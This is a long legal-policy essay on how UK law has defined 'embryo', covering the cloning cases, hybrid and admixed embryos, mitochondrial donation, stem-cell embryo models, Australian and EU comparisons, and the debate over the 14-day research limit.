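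The 2001 Act worked because it left "embryo" undefined. The word therefore kept its ordinary meaning, which Mr Justice Crane had accepted includes an embryo made by CNR. Blears must have been wrong when she told the Conservative spokesman Liam Fox that the word had the same definition as in the 1990 Act. The High Court had just held that the 1990 definition required fertilisation, so an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation" would have been a contradiction in terms and the ban would have applied to nothing. When two Conservative MPs, Andrew Lansley and the future prime minister David Cameron, asked why the government did not amend the 1990 Act instead, Blears answered that the amendments might be extensive and the matter was urgent. A better reason was that adding the ban to section 3 of the 1990 Act, as Lansley proposed, would have subjected it to the definition in section 1.

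The offence did not quite match the Act's title. Splitting an early embryo in two to produce identical twins is a form of cloning, but the offence did not cover it because the twins come from a fertilised egg. Only the HFEA's refusal to license the procedure for treatment prevented it. The Act did cover parthenogenesis, even though that does not make an exact copy of anybody.

### The gaps that critics named

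Almost nobody in either House defended reproductive cloning. Critics complained that the bill did too little, and the Conservative MP John Redwood asked whether it would be better "to go to sea in a boat than in a sieve". Baroness Walmsley, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that the bill gave cloned embryos only one of the four protections that the 1990 Act gave fertilised embryos. The bill left out the rules on implantation in animals, export and experiments after 14 days.

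Export was the most practical of these gaps. Clinics already froze embryos routinely, so a laboratory could have made a cloned embryo in Britain and shipped it to a doctor abroad. Blears admitted nothing in the law would prevent this. She knew of nobody who wanted to do it, and hoped the HFEA would use its influence over the clinics it licensed.

Brennan found another real gap, in the law on attempted crimes. In the committee debate, recorded in Hansard, he explained that an attempt has to be "more than merely preparatory". A doctor could therefore have built up a stock of cloned embryos for implantation and committed no crime until he was about to begin the procedure. Brennan proposed treating anyone who created or kept such an embryo without an HFEA licence as intending to commit the offence. The minister objected that this would turn researchers into criminals. Brennan said that a researcher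 could apply for a licence, but the High Court had just taken away the HFEA's power to grant one. His amendment would therefore have banned research that the government meant to keep legal, and he withdrew it.

The legal gaps over animal and artificial wombs had little practical effect. The 1990 Act says that no licence can authorise placing an embryo in an animal, but after the High Court ruling that rule no longer applied to cloned embryos. Hunt doubted that such a pregnancy would work, and no artificial womb could carry an embryo to birth. Parliament could have closed the gap for animals by adding a few words. Artificial wombs would have been harder, because a culture dish also keeps an embryo alive outside the body, and the drafter would have had to distinguish the two.

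The Court of Appeal closed all these gaps on 18 January 2002, when it brought cloned embryos back under the 1990 Act. Another gap, concerning animal eggs, remained. Baroness Knight, a Conservative, had said that an American scientist was creating human embryos with cows' eggs, and that no court had decided whether the result was human. Neither the bill nor the appeal could settle that question, because both Acts applied only to a "human" embryo. Hunt replied that the government would legislate against such mixtures when it had parliamentary time, and that it had asked funding bodies not to support the work in the meantime.

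It is hard to say how urgent any of this was. The ministers' main worry was Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor. According to Brennan, Antinori and an American colleague spoke of 200 women ready for a cloning implant, eight of them British. Lord Winston, a professor of fertility studies, thought any attempt would almost certainly fail because most of the embryos would have faulty chromosomes. He added that British doctors who helped would lose their licences. But Hunt conceded that the HFEA could not stop cloning by controlling the supply of eggs, because the 1990 Act covered stored eggs and eggs used for fertilisation, but not fresh eggs used for cloning.

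### A word broad enough for a new test

In another dispute of those years, the 1990 Act's wording posed little obstacle. Raj and Shahana Hashmi, from Leeds, had a young son, Zain, with beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. A transplant from a sibling with matching tissue might cure him. Their clinic asked the HFEA for permission to take one cell from each of the couple's in vitro fertilisation embryos and test it for both the disease and a tissue match with Zain. The HFEA agreed in February 2002.

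Under the Act, the HFEA could license practices that help women to carry children, including ones "designed to determine whether embryos are suitable" for placing in a woman. The Act did not mention tissue typing. Josephine Quintavalle, founder of the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, went to court to argue that the HFEA had exceeded its powers. BioNews' *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means* explains that her side took "suitable" to mean capable of becoming a healthy child. The HFEA argued that Mrs Hashmi could reasonably think an embryo unsuitable if it could not also help Zain.

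In December 2002 the High Court ruled for Quintavalle, holding in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* that tissue typing was not necessary or desirable for helping a woman to carry a child. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision the following spring. On 28 April 2005 five Law Lords unanimously agreed with the Court of Appeal. According to the case summary of *Quintavalle v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*, the House of Lords said the adjective "suitable" "leaves its content to be determined entirely by context".

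A word like "suitable" names no method, quantity or origin, so a new technique cannot easily fall outside it. It leaves the decision to whoever applies it, which under the 1990 Act is the HFEA, but it excludes almost nothing. *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"* (Dyer, 2005) quotes Lord Hoffmann as saying that if "suitable" can include choosing a child's sex for social reasons, the Act cannot be said to rule out selection for any other characteristic the mother might want. He thought the HFEA was unlikely to allow it, and Lord Brown thought Parliament would step in at once if it did. The Independent's *Lords lifts final legal barrier to 'saviour siblings'* reports Lord Hoffmann's point that Parliament could impose its own decision through regulations.

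The ruling also gave Mrs Hashmi an alternative to selective abortion. BioNews observes that if the court had forbidden the test, she could still lawfully have conceived naturally, tested each pregnancy and ended those that did not match. But the litigation took more than three years from the grant of the licence, and by 2005 six attempts at treatment had failed to give the Hashmis a matching child.

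This kind of discretion depends on the Act's licensing rule, which makes an unforeseen test illegal unless the regulator allows it. The regulator has this discretion only over things the Act covers.

### Embryos that might not be human

On 7 November 2006 the HFEA received two applications that raised Baroness Knight's question. Researchers at King's College London and Newcastle University could not get enough human eggs for stem cell research, so they wanted to carry out CNR with an animal egg and the nucleus of a human body cell. Almost all the DNA in the resulting embryo would be human. The rest would come from the animal's mitochondria, small structures outside the nucleus that supply the cell with energy.

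The original Act required a licence for mixing human and animal gametes, but that rule did not apply here because the human cell was a body cell. The HFEA had authority only if the product was a "live human embryo". After the 2003 cloning judgment, the way an embryo was created no longer mattered, so the HFEA had to decide whether the product itself fitted that description.

It used two tests, which the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *The HFEA and the current regulatory framework* examines. The first was whether the embryo contained a full human genome. Three groups of advisers thought it did, because the animal mitochondria contribute very little information to the cell. The second was whether anyone could clearly prove that the embryo would never be viable. That test came from Lord Millett's description, in the cloning case, of a human embryo as having "the normal potential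 to develop" into a foetus and eventually a human being.

The committee accepted the first test and thought the second was circular. Nobody could find out whether such an embryo was viable without implanting it in a woman, and implanting it was illegal. Perversely, if scientists did prove that the embryos could not develop, the research would become completely unregulated.

In January 2007 the HFEA announced that hybrid embryos probably fell within its remit, but it put off considering the applications until it had consulted the public. Its chair told the committee that the consultation was partly meant to establish whether the proposals were within that remit. The committee replied, rightly, that consulting the public could not settle a legal question. It also criticised the HFEA for waiting for the applications even though scientists had announced their plans early in 2006. The HFEA licensed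 both projects in January 2008, fourteen months after they applied.

The HFEA's hesitation was understandable. A court will normally respect a regulator's judgement of what is "suitable", but the court itself decides what counts as "human", because that word sets the limit of the regulator's authority. If the HFEA wrongly classed an embryo as human, it would be acting beyond its powers, and if it wrongly classed one as not human, laboratories could use it without regulation. The minister responsible told the committee that the regulator could make judgements beyond the legislation if they were within its spirit. The committee largely agreed, but it also expected a court challenge. The HFEA had been asking for clearer legislation since 2002.

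### The definition of 2008

In response to this request, the government introduced a bill in the House of Lords on 8 November 2007 (Department of Health, 2007). It became the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, which amended the 1990 Act. The new wording took effect on 1 October 2009, almost eight years after the High Court ruling. The table compares the old and new wording of the 1990 Act.

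| Provision | As enacted in 1990 | Since October 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition, section 1(1)(a) | "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete" | "a live human embryo", except a human admixed embryo |
| Earlier stages, section 1(1)(b) | "an egg in the process of fertilisation" | An egg in the process of fertilisation, or "undergoing any other process capable of resulting in an embryo" |
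| Start of the 14-day limit, section 3(4) | "the day when the gametes are mixed" | "the day on which the process of creating the embryo began" |
| Ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, section 3(3)(d) | No licence could authorise it | Repealed |

Parliament removed from the main definition the four words that had caused the litigation. The official notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* explain that the definition "no longer assumes that an embryo can only be created by fertilisation". Courts no longer have to stretch the wording to cover CNR, and a scientist can see from the text that she needs a licence. The Act also sets the day from which the 14-day limit runs for a cloned embryo.

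The second row instead extends the Act to an egg that is not yet an embryo but is undergoing a process "capable of" producing one. This test of capacity leaves some doubt about the first experiment with a new process, since nobody may know what the process can produce until someone has tried it. Parliament opened the wording to any process, but kept the assumption that the process starts from an egg. If a scientist started from some other cell, the Act would apply only once the product was itself a live human embryo.

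### A category for human-animal mixtures

Parliament settled the argument over hybrids by taking them out of the definition of an embryo and giving them a name of their own. Section 4A(6) lists five kinds of "human admixed embryo":

1. an animal egg or cell whose nucleus a scientist has replaced with human genetic material, as the 2006 applicants proposed
2. an embryo made from human and animal gametes, or from one human and one animal pronucleus (the nucleus that each gamete contributes to a newly fertilised egg)
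3. a human embryo with animal DNA introduced into one or more of its cells
4. a human embryo with one or more animal cells added
5. any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA "but in which the animal DNA is not predominant"

The first four describe things that scientists knew how to do or had proposed. The fifth covers whatever they invent later, and it classifies an embryo by its composition instead of the method used to make it. Adding a general class makes a named list much safer, but this one has a weakness because the Act does not say how to measure which DNA predominates. The measure might be the number of DNA letters, working genes or cells from each species, and these could give different answers for an embryo that is close to half human and half animal.

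A laboratory needs a licence to create, keep or use a human admixed embryo. No licence can authorise keeping one beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes first, and nobody may place one in a woman or an animal. The HFEA no longer has to ask whether a hybrid is human or viable. Section 4A(1) also forbids placing any embryo that is not human in a woman, which covers embryos with too much animal DNA to fit any of the five kinds.

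### Permitted embryos

The 2008 Act also replaced the 2001 ban. Section 3(2) now forbids placing in a woman any embryo "other than a permitted embryo", a term that section 3ZA defines narrowly. A permitted embryo must result from the fertilisation of an egg from a woman's ovaries by sperm from a man's testes. Nobody may have altered the nuclear or mitochondrial DNA of the egg, sperm or embryo, and the embryo may contain no cells except those produced by its own division.

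Parliament therefore brought origin back to define which embryos a doctor may implant, after removing it from the main definition. When origin determined what the Act covered, embryos made by a new technique escaped control, but under the implantation rule a doctor may not implant them until Parliament allows it. The 2001 Act had used the same approach with one condition, and the 2008 Act added several more, so even an embryo made by fertilisation can fail to qualify.

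Gene editing shows how well this approach can work. When scientists announced CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing tool, in 2012, British law already barred anyone from implanting an embryo with altered DNA, so Parliament did not need to foresee the technique. The law also bars implanting embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, because those eggs and sperm do not come from ovaries or testes.

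A rule like this is bound to forbid something useful sooner or later. In 2008 Parliament could already see that the rule would forbid one useful technique, a treatment to stop mothers passing on mitochondrial disease, so it gave ministers the power to make an exception.

### Powers to change the definitions

The 2008 Act contains several update powers, each with a different limit. Section 1(6) lets the Secretary of State make regulations expanding the definitions of "embryo", "eggs", "sperm" and "gametes" when the Secretary of State considers this "necessary or desirable" in light of developments in science or medicine. The regulations can only add to the definitions, so removing something that turns out to be harmless takes a new Act.

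Under section 1(7), the minister also cannot use the power on anything that contains "any nuclear or mitochondrial DNA that is not human". This presumably keeps ministers from blurring the line between human embryos and the admixed category, but the word "any" makes the limit strict. If scientists grew an embryo-like structure from human cells and inserted one jellyfish gene to make it glow, a common laboratory technique, the minister could not add it to the definition of an embryo, even though the same structure without the gene would qualify.

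The admixed category has a separate update power, in section 4A(11), which might cover the glowing structure. It lets a minister amend the five descriptions, but not repeal them, and add to what "embryo" means in that section. This power is more flexible than section 1(6) because a minister can reword a description as well as add to it. No minister had used section 1(6) by May 2024, so the best evidence of how an update power works in practice comes from the mitochondrial exception.

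### Mitochondrial donation, from power to births

A child inherits mitochondria from its mother, and faults in their DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. Mitochondrial donation replaces the faulty mitochondria with healthy ones from another woman's egg. In maternal spindle transfer, the embryologist moves the mother's chromosomes into a donor egg whose own chromosomes have been removed, and then fertilises it. In pronuclear transfer, the embryologist fertilises both eggs first, then replaces the donor egg's pronuclei with the two from the parents. Either way, the child has nuclear DNA from its parents and mitochondrial DNA from the donor.

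Section 3ZA(5) lets regulations treat such an egg or embryo as permitted if it has gone through "a prescribed process designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease". "Prescribed" means the regulations must name the process. The table shows how long each step took.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The power comes into force | 1 October 2009 | |
| The government publishes draft regulations | 22 December 2014 | Over 5 years |
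| Both Houses approve the draft | February 2015 | About 2 months |
| The minister makes the regulations | 4 March 2015 | Days |
| The regulations come into force | 29 October 2015 | Almost 8 months |
| Newcastle's first eight births appear in a medical journal | July 2025 | Over 9½ years |

Parliament's part of the process was quick. TSO's *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015), the official publisher's entry, dates the draft to 22 December 2014, and HFEA's *Regulating mitochondrial donation* (2015) records Parliament's approval in February 2015. The vote in the Lords was 280 to 48, according to BioNews' *UK mitochondrial donation regulations introduced*. The regulations allow only maternal spindle transfer and pronuclear transfer.

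Scientific review and licensing took most of the time. Before the draft regulations, the HFEA ran scientific reviews and a public consultation. On the day the regulations came into force, its chair told clinics in *Introduction of new licensing and regulatory system for mitochondrial donation* (2015) that no clinic in the world had yet offered the treatment. Each clinic still needed an extension to its licence, and an HFEA committee had to approve each patient. At the end of 2016, British clinics were still waiting to start, while a mother who had lost two children to mitochondrial disease had already given birth abroad after the treatment. The *New England Journal of Medicine* reported the eight Newcastle births in July 2025, according to *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the treatment's safety.

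Almost sixteen years passed between the power and the published results. Some of the affected families will have grown too old for treatment in that time, which is a serious loss. But no British clinic could have implanted such an embryo outside the HFEA's control during those years.

Practice in other countries makes Parliament's caution look better. Liu describes a *Nature* investigation that found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas selling the technique as an infertility treatment to women who have no mitochondrial disease. One clinic in Kyiv offered packages from $7,400. The evidence that it helps is thin. A 2023 study of 25 women, which had no control group, recorded six successful births, and a 2019 study of 30 recorded one. Parliament limited the exception to preventing serious mitochondrial disease, as well as to a named process, so a British clinic could not lawfully sell the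 technique as a treatment for infertility alone.

The same pace would be much more dangerous under section 1(6). A delay in permitting a technique makes patients wait, but a delay in adding something to the definition of an embryo lets laboratories work on it without a licence. Even if section 1(6) regulations passed through Parliament in two months, someone would first have to notice the new technique, decide that the Act did not cover it and draft the regulations.

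### What "embryo" still leaves undefined

That decision is difficult because the Act still defines an embryo only as "a live human embryo". The 1990 wording was also circular, but it referred to fertilisation, which is a recognisable event. Without that reference, the definition depends almost entirely on the ordinary meaning of "embryo".

The Act does not specify whether an embryo must be able to develop into a baby, or how far it must be able to develop. It does not specify whether an embryo needs the cells that form the placenta, or whether something that begins to resemble an embryo only at a later stage counts. It also does not define "live", although many embryos stop dividing after a few days while some of their cells survive. The extension in section 1(1)(b) is unclear for the same reasons, because it depends on whether a process is "capable of resulting in an embryo".

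Parliament could have defined an embryo by its potential to develop. In the 2001 debate, the Labour MP Lynne Jones reminded the Commons that its Science and Technology Committee had recommended covering any manipulation of cells that produces an organism "potentially capable of growing into a human". But the hybrid applications showed that such a test is hard to apply, because nobody can lawfully implant an embryo to find out what it might become.

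Leaving the word "embryo" open was defensible in 2008, when everything biologists called a human embryo had begun as an egg. Scientists have since learned to grow embryo models from stem cells, without an egg, and the Act gives no test for when a model has become an embryo.

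## Embryo models and definitions based on capacity

Scientists grow embryo models from pluripotent stem cells rather than from an egg and sperm. These stem cells can turn into any tissue in the body, and scientists take them from embryos or make them by reprogramming skin or blood cells. In a three-dimensional culture with the right chemical signals, the cells specialise and arrange themselves much as the cells of an embryo do. According to *Advocating distinct regulatory paths for embryos and embryo-like structures* (Cave, 2025), scientists first made such models from mouse cells in 2018 and from human cells in 2021.

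Embryo models vary widely. A blastoid imitates a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that an embryo forms at five to seven days. The outer layer of a blastocyst helps form the placenta, and the inner cluster of cells becomes the body. A gastruloid imitates gastrulation, the rearrangement of cells in the third week that produces the three layers from which the organs grow. Some gastruloids have all three layers but lack tissues that a placenta would need. Other models copy only part of the embryo, such as trunk-like structures that show how the spinal cord develops alongside nearby muscle and bone at around day 28.

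Researchers want embryo models because donated embryos are scarce and the law forbids growing them past 14 days. Jackson notes in *Regulating embryo models in the UK* (2024) that as many as 70 per cent of embryos never lead to a live birth, and nobody knows why. A laboratory could make thousands of models, edit their genes and use them to test whether a medicine harms early development.

The human models still fall well short of embryos. Cave says that they have low success rates, contain cells that should not be there, and deteriorate after a few days. Mouse models have developed further, and some have grown a beating, heart-like structure and the beginnings of a forebrain. Nobody knows whether a human model could start a pregnancy, because testing this would require transferring one to a woman's uterus.

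### The British definition applied to a blastoid

Since 2009 the 1990 Act has covered "a live human embryo". A blastoid made of living human cells is live and human on any ordinary reading, and it is not a human admixed embryo unless someone adds animal DNA. The Act also covers an egg undergoing a process capable of producing an embryo, but a blastoid does not start from an egg. Whether the Act covers a blastoid therefore depends on whether it is an embryo in the ordinary sense of the word.

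When a voluntary code of practice for research on embryo models appeared in July 2024, the HFEA's chief executive said that the models "are not human embryos in the current law". The HFEA gave little reasoning beyond saying that they mimic aspects of early development but are not the same as embryos. Jackson offers more reasoning, noting that one dictionary defines an embryo as unborn human offspring, that another starts from the fertilised egg, and that most scientists do not call the models embryos.

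The dictionaries are weak support, since an embryo made by CNR does not come from a fertilised egg either, and the House of Lords held in 2003 that the Act covered it. Usage is a better argument, because both sides in the cloning case accepted that people would naturally call a CNR embryo an embryo, and few people would call today's blastoids embryos. But usage could change as the models improve.

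Cave, a professor of healthcare law, therefore distinguishes a model, which is useful even though it is inaccurate in some details, from a replica, which reproduces the original closely. A laboratory might make a replica by accident, for example if it tests how long a model survives and the model keeps developing. She thinks the British definition is broad enough to cover some replicas if the HFEA changes its position, a court rules that they are covered, or a minister uses the update power.

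Jackson agrees that the Supreme Court or a minister could bring models within the Act, though she thinks a court would have to strain the rules of interpretation. She seems right about the models of 2026, but less so about a true replica. In 2003 Lord Bingham compared the organisms and gave little weight to how scientists had made them. Lord Steyn said that the Act's protective purpose was not tied to any particular way of creating an embryo. If experts could not tell a replica from an embryo without knowing how it was made, a court following those speeches would struggle to explain why the Act covered only the embryo.

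Reclassifying the replicas as embryos would subject them to the full rules at once, because the Act gives the HFEA no power to apply lighter rules to some embryos than to others. Every laboratory making them would need a licence, and anyone who kept one past 14 days could go to prison for up to ten years. The Act allows embryo research only for listed purposes, which do not include testing medicines for toxicity, so the law would prohibit one of the most promising uses of models. A court ruling would also apply to past work, so a team that had relied on the HFEA's 2024 statement might learn that it had been creating embryos without a licence.

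The Act also gives scientists an incentive to replace embryos with good enough models, because the HFEA must refuse a licence for embryo research that they could do without embryos. But if a model becomes so good that it counts as an embryo, it is no longer an alternative to using one.

### A gap in the implantation rule

The 2008 amendments forbid placing in a woman "an embryo other than a permitted embryo". Jackson points out that if an embryo model is not an embryo, the rule does not apply to it, and a doctor could lawfully transfer the model to a woman's womb.

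The HFEA, unlike Jackson, says that British law does not allow embryo models in treatment, though the same statement says that they are not embryos. It does not name the law, and the wording of the implantation rule supports Jackson's view better. The practical risk is small, since a doctor who used one in a patient would endanger the patient and breach professional duties. But Parliament designed the rule to stop techniques it had not foreseen, and the rule does not cover embryo models because it applies only to embryos.

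### How Australia came to license blastoids

Australia's Research Involving Human Embryos Act 2002 avoids most of these gaps. It covers a discrete entity that arises from fertilisation or from "any other process that initiates organised development of a biological entity". In the second case, the entity must have a human genome, altered or not, and the potential to develop at least until the primitive streak appears. The definition applies only up to eight weeks of development. Because it does not require an egg or a particular technique, the defining feature of an entity made without fertilisation is its capacity to develop.

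In 2020 a laboratory at Monash University in Melbourne found that skin cells it was reprogramming had formed structures like blastocysts, which it named iBlastoids. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) describes what followed in *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023). The laboratory contacted NHMRC's embryo licensing committee on 29 June 2020 and agreed in July to pause making iBlastoids. In October the committee decided that iBlastoids were human embryos. It drew up a new application form for embryos made without fertilisation and issued a licence on 19 October 2022, by which time the team had made no iBlastoids for over two years.

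Under the committee's published guidance, the entity must be an "intact conceptus", a phrase that does not appear in the definition. It must have the potential to develop all the parts of a normal embryo, including the tissues that form the placenta. It does not have to form a primitive streak, as long as it could reach the corresponding stage. The blastoid qualified because it had counterparts of the outer layer, the cavity and the inner cells. In 2023, according to the NHMRC, the committee decided that one type of gastruloid was not an embryo because it lacked some of the supporting tissues. The committee has narrowed a very wide clause by interpretation, and says that this allows useful research on incomplete structures.

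This kind of legal interpretation largely halted embryo-model research in Australia from 2020 to 2022, but the research was under way again by 2026. NHMRC (2026) reports that Monash had made 37,017 blastoids under its licence by 28 February 2026, 9,548 of them in the previous six months. The licence allows 117,010. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, was therefore out of date when it wrote in June 2026 that such interpretation had "effectively halted" the research.

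The research continues under conditions written for embryos. The review *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* records that skin-cell donors must consent specifically to the making of iBlastoids. The team must end each experiment before day 14, or sooner if it sees signs of the primitive streak. Only one of Australia's four active licences, held by Monash, covers embryo models. The other three projects had used eleven embryos in total by the end of February 2026, so nearly everything the committee counts as an embryo under its current licences is a structure grown from stem cells or reprogrammed skin cells.

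Australia's experience is the main evidence that a broad catch-all definition can cover too much. The Act exists to address public concern about human reproduction and the use of embryos. Nobody has shown that an iBlastoid could become a baby, and the Monash team had not grown any past day 11 when it first reported the work. Two years is a long time to pause work for the sake of supervising such a structure. But this evidence comes from one laboratory in one country, and nobody knows how many other teams would have worked on embryo models under a less strict rule.

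The definition worked rather well. Monash knew whom to ask and had an answer in about four months, without a court case or a new Act. Most of the delay came afterwards, while the regulator adapted a licensing system meant for other kinds of embryo. A broad definition would have done less harm if the committee had been able to apply lighter rules to the things the definition unexpectedly covered.

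### Testing for capacity

A capacity test classifies something by what it could become. The only way to learn whether an embryo model could become a person is to try to gestate it, and that experiment is off limits. For this reason, Jackson calls the potential of an embryo model "unknown and, for the time being, unknowable". Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, likewise argues that regulation based on developmental potential runs into uncertainty that nobody can remove.

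Australia reduces the problem by naming an early stage that a scientist can look for in a dish. But the first team to make a new structure can find out whether it can reach that stage only by growing it, and if it can, the team needed a licence before making it.

Better culture methods can also increase the capacity of an embryo or embryo model that has not itself changed. When Parliament set the 14-day limit in 1990, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory that long. Culture methods have since improved, and scientists now destroy embryos at day 14 because the law requires it. In the same way, a new recipe published by one laboratory could give another laboratory's model the potential to reach the primitive-streak stage. The Australian committee accepts this, and limits each decision to one specific model and to the science at the time.

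Classifying models by how complete they are has not produced a stable definition either. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries follow, separated "integrated" models, which have the supporting tissues and might develop further, from "non-integrated" ones. Cave notes that scientists can change a model's class during a study by adding the missing parts. The society has since dropped the distinction, as BioNews' *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended* reports, so a statute that had copied the 2021 wording would already be out of date.

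### Activated eggs in the EU Court of Justice

European patent law shows how much the scope of a definition depends on the capacity it names. A 1998 EU directive bars patents on uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes, but does not define an embryo. In *Brüstle v Greenpeace* (2011), the EU Court of Justice considered a German researcher's patent on nerve-cell precursors made from embryonic stem cells. It held that "human embryo" covers a fertilised egg, an unfertilised egg that has received the nucleus of a mature cell, and an unfertilised egg that has started dividing by parthenogenesis, because all three are "capable of commencing the process of development of a human being".

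International Stem Cell Corporation then applied for British patents on stem cells from eggs activated by parthenogenesis. The UK patent office refused, relying on *Brüstle*. The company answered that such an egg can start developing but cannot finish. Some genes work only in the copy inherited from the father, and without them the egg cannot form the supporting tissues properly, so development stops at about the blastocyst stage. The High Court in London asked the EU court whether such an egg is still an embryo.

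In *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014), the court ruled that an unfertilised egg that has started to develop is a human embryo only if it has "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being". National courts must use current scientific knowledge to decide whether it has that capacity.

The same kind of egg therefore counted as an embryo in 2011 but probably did not in 2014. In *Brüstle* the court had relied on written submissions that treated activated eggs as equivalent to fertilised ones in this respect, and by 2014 it had better information. It also changed the required capacity from beginning a process to completing it.

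The word "inherent" partly deals with the problem of improving techniques, because under the 2014 test a court looks at what the egg can do by itself and ignores what a laboratory might add. In 2004 scientists in Japan altered genes to produce a live mouse from two sets of egg chromosomes, and the company had amended its applications to exclude extra genetic manipulation of that kind.

An embryo model's own capacity is harder to separate from outside help than an ordinary embryo's, because the model depends on laboratory manipulation from the start. If a blastoid develops further in a better culture medium, one could say either that the medium revealed an existing capacity or that it supplied a new one. The problem is milder for ordinary embryos but still exists, since an IVF embryo becomes a baby only if a doctor transfers it to a womb. A capacity test has to specify how much outside help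 it assumes, and neither the EU ruling nor the Australian statute does so fully.

The EU ruling concerned eggs, so it does not govern blastoids directly. A court applying the same test would probably find that a blastoid that dies after a few days is not an embryo. The Australian committee, which also applied a capacity test, found that such a blastoid is an embryo. The difference arises mainly because the Australian test requires only the capacity to reach the third week of development, which is much easier to meet than the EU test's requirement of a capacity to become a human being.

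### Counting to 14

The British research limit is easy to apply to an embryo from a clinic. The 14 days start on the day the process of creating the embryo began, and time in storage does not count. A laboratory that creates an embryo on 1 March must stop growing it by the end of 14 March, or earlier if the primitive streak appears. Mary Warnock, whose committee proposed the limit, liked it because it was easy to check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

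Counting 14 days makes little sense for a structure that does not start at the beginning of embryonic development. The process of creating a model from skin cells might begin when the scientist starts reprogramming the cells, which takes weeks, or when she puts the resulting stem cells together. If it begins with the reprogramming, the 14 days could run out before anything like an embryo exists. If it begins when the stem cells are put together, the limit could come too late. Jackson cites evidence that a model can jump to a stage equivalent to day 17 without forming a primitive streak. A model that did so on its fourth day would already be past the stage the law was meant to protect, but could lawfully be grown for another ten days.

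Looking for the primitive streak does not solve this, because scientists can hasten, delay or suppress such features in a model. According to thirteen of the publications covered by the systematic review *Ethical, legal, regulatory, and policy issues concerning embryoids*, the 14-day rule or the streak is irrelevant to models because they do not follow normal development. In Britain the problem is hypothetical as long as models fall outside the Act.

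Australia's NHMRC lets an embryo model develop only as far as the form and molecular features of a normal embryo at day 14, however many days that takes. This rule serves the purpose of the 14-day limit much better than counting days does, but an inspector can no longer check compliance by reading dates in a laboratory notebook.

The committee's guidance excludes from the definition anything with the features of an embryo older than eight weeks, such as organs, limbs and a heartbeat. But a normal embryo's heart starts beating in about the fourth week. Read literally, the guidance would mean that a human model stopped being an embryo once it grew a beating heart, as some mouse models nearly have. The committee would presumably reject that reading.

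### A separate category for models

*Human stem cell-based embryo models*, a November 2024 report by a Nuffield Council on Bioethics working group chaired by Cave, recommended three changes to the 1990 Act. They would state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban the transfer of a model into a woman or an animal, and provide for a "regulatory sandbox". In the sandbox, a regulator would supervise researchers while trying out rules, to learn which models need regulating and on what basis.

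The group thought it too early to fix a legal limit on how far a model may develop. In the meantime, it wants the voluntary code of practice to rule out models that could feel pain or have awareness, and work intended to explore gestation outside the body. The code would also rule out late-stage models genetically altered so that they cannot feel pain. This last exclusion is sensible, because a laboratory could otherwise satisfy the rule on pain by removing a model's capacity to feel it. A committee would set a limit for each project, below these thresholds.

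Cave would keep embryos and embryo models in separate categories even if a model were a replica of an embryo. She compares a replica to a synthetic diamond, which has the same physical and chemical properties as a natural one but is valued differently because of its origin. The comparison shows that origin can matter, but not that it should matter for embryo models. The Warnock Report, which recommended allowing embryo research for up to 14 days, recorded opponents' objection that each embryo is a potential human being. That objection would apply equally to a replica with the same potential. Cave's stronger argument is practical. Laboratories make and use models and embryos differently, so rules for donors' embryos fit models badly. The law can still give the same protection to the morally important features of both.

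Her proposal would bring back origin as a defining feature, the approach that failed in 2001. It would be safer this time because both categories would have rules, and anything that fell outside one would usually fall within the other. The drafting would still need care. Scientists hope to grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, and a clause that covered everything "derived from stem cells" would put embryos made by fertilising those eggs in the wrong category.

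Others would regulate models as embryos if they have a potential like that of an embryo. *Beyond integration*, a paper on benchmarks for developmental potential, reports that Australian, Dutch and Swedish experts favour this. They argue that the law has no good reason to treat two things differently if they can develop in the same way. Separate rules could also let a laboratory avoid the 14-day limit by building the same organism from stem cells. Holm doubts that consistency is worth so much, because embryo law in most countries is a historical political compromise rather than a principle, and extending it to new things would not change that.

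The separate category is the better choice for the models that exist now, because full embryo regulation would block useful work on structures that fall apart within days. If a model were a true replica of an embryo, Parliament could reasonably keep it under a different licensing scheme, but weaker limits than those on embryos would be hard to defend.

### What Parliament and ministers have done

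The HFEA asked the government in November 2023 to update the Act, and suggested that some statutory regulation of embryo models might be proportionate in future. In July 2025 the health minister Baroness Merron told the House of Lords that there had been "no formal assessment" of how to regulate embryo models and that the government was still considering the HFEA's priorities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025). The Nuffield Council was still pressing for its three amendments in June 2026, and Parliament had not changed the law by early December.

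The Nuffield Council on Bioethics published its separate review of the 14-day rule on 8 December 2026. It recommends an upper limit of 30 days, so that scientists can study the first formation of organs and the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. A team that wanted to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a time limit for its project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence. The HFEA had already proposed case-by-case permission up to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

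More than 200 people took part in the public discussions for the review. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) records that most members of its citizens' summit wanted to keep a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it. They regarded the ability to feel pain as a line that research should not cross.

Scientists who responded to the report mostly talked about miscarriage and birth defects. The ethicist Anna Smajdor was sceptical. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she observes that the original limit restricted almost nobody, because no laboratory could reach it, and that scientists began asking for an extension once they could reach it. She also points out that the public hears about the benefits from the people who stand to gain most. Her history is right and is a reason to discount the promised benefits,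 but it does not show that the research would be useless.

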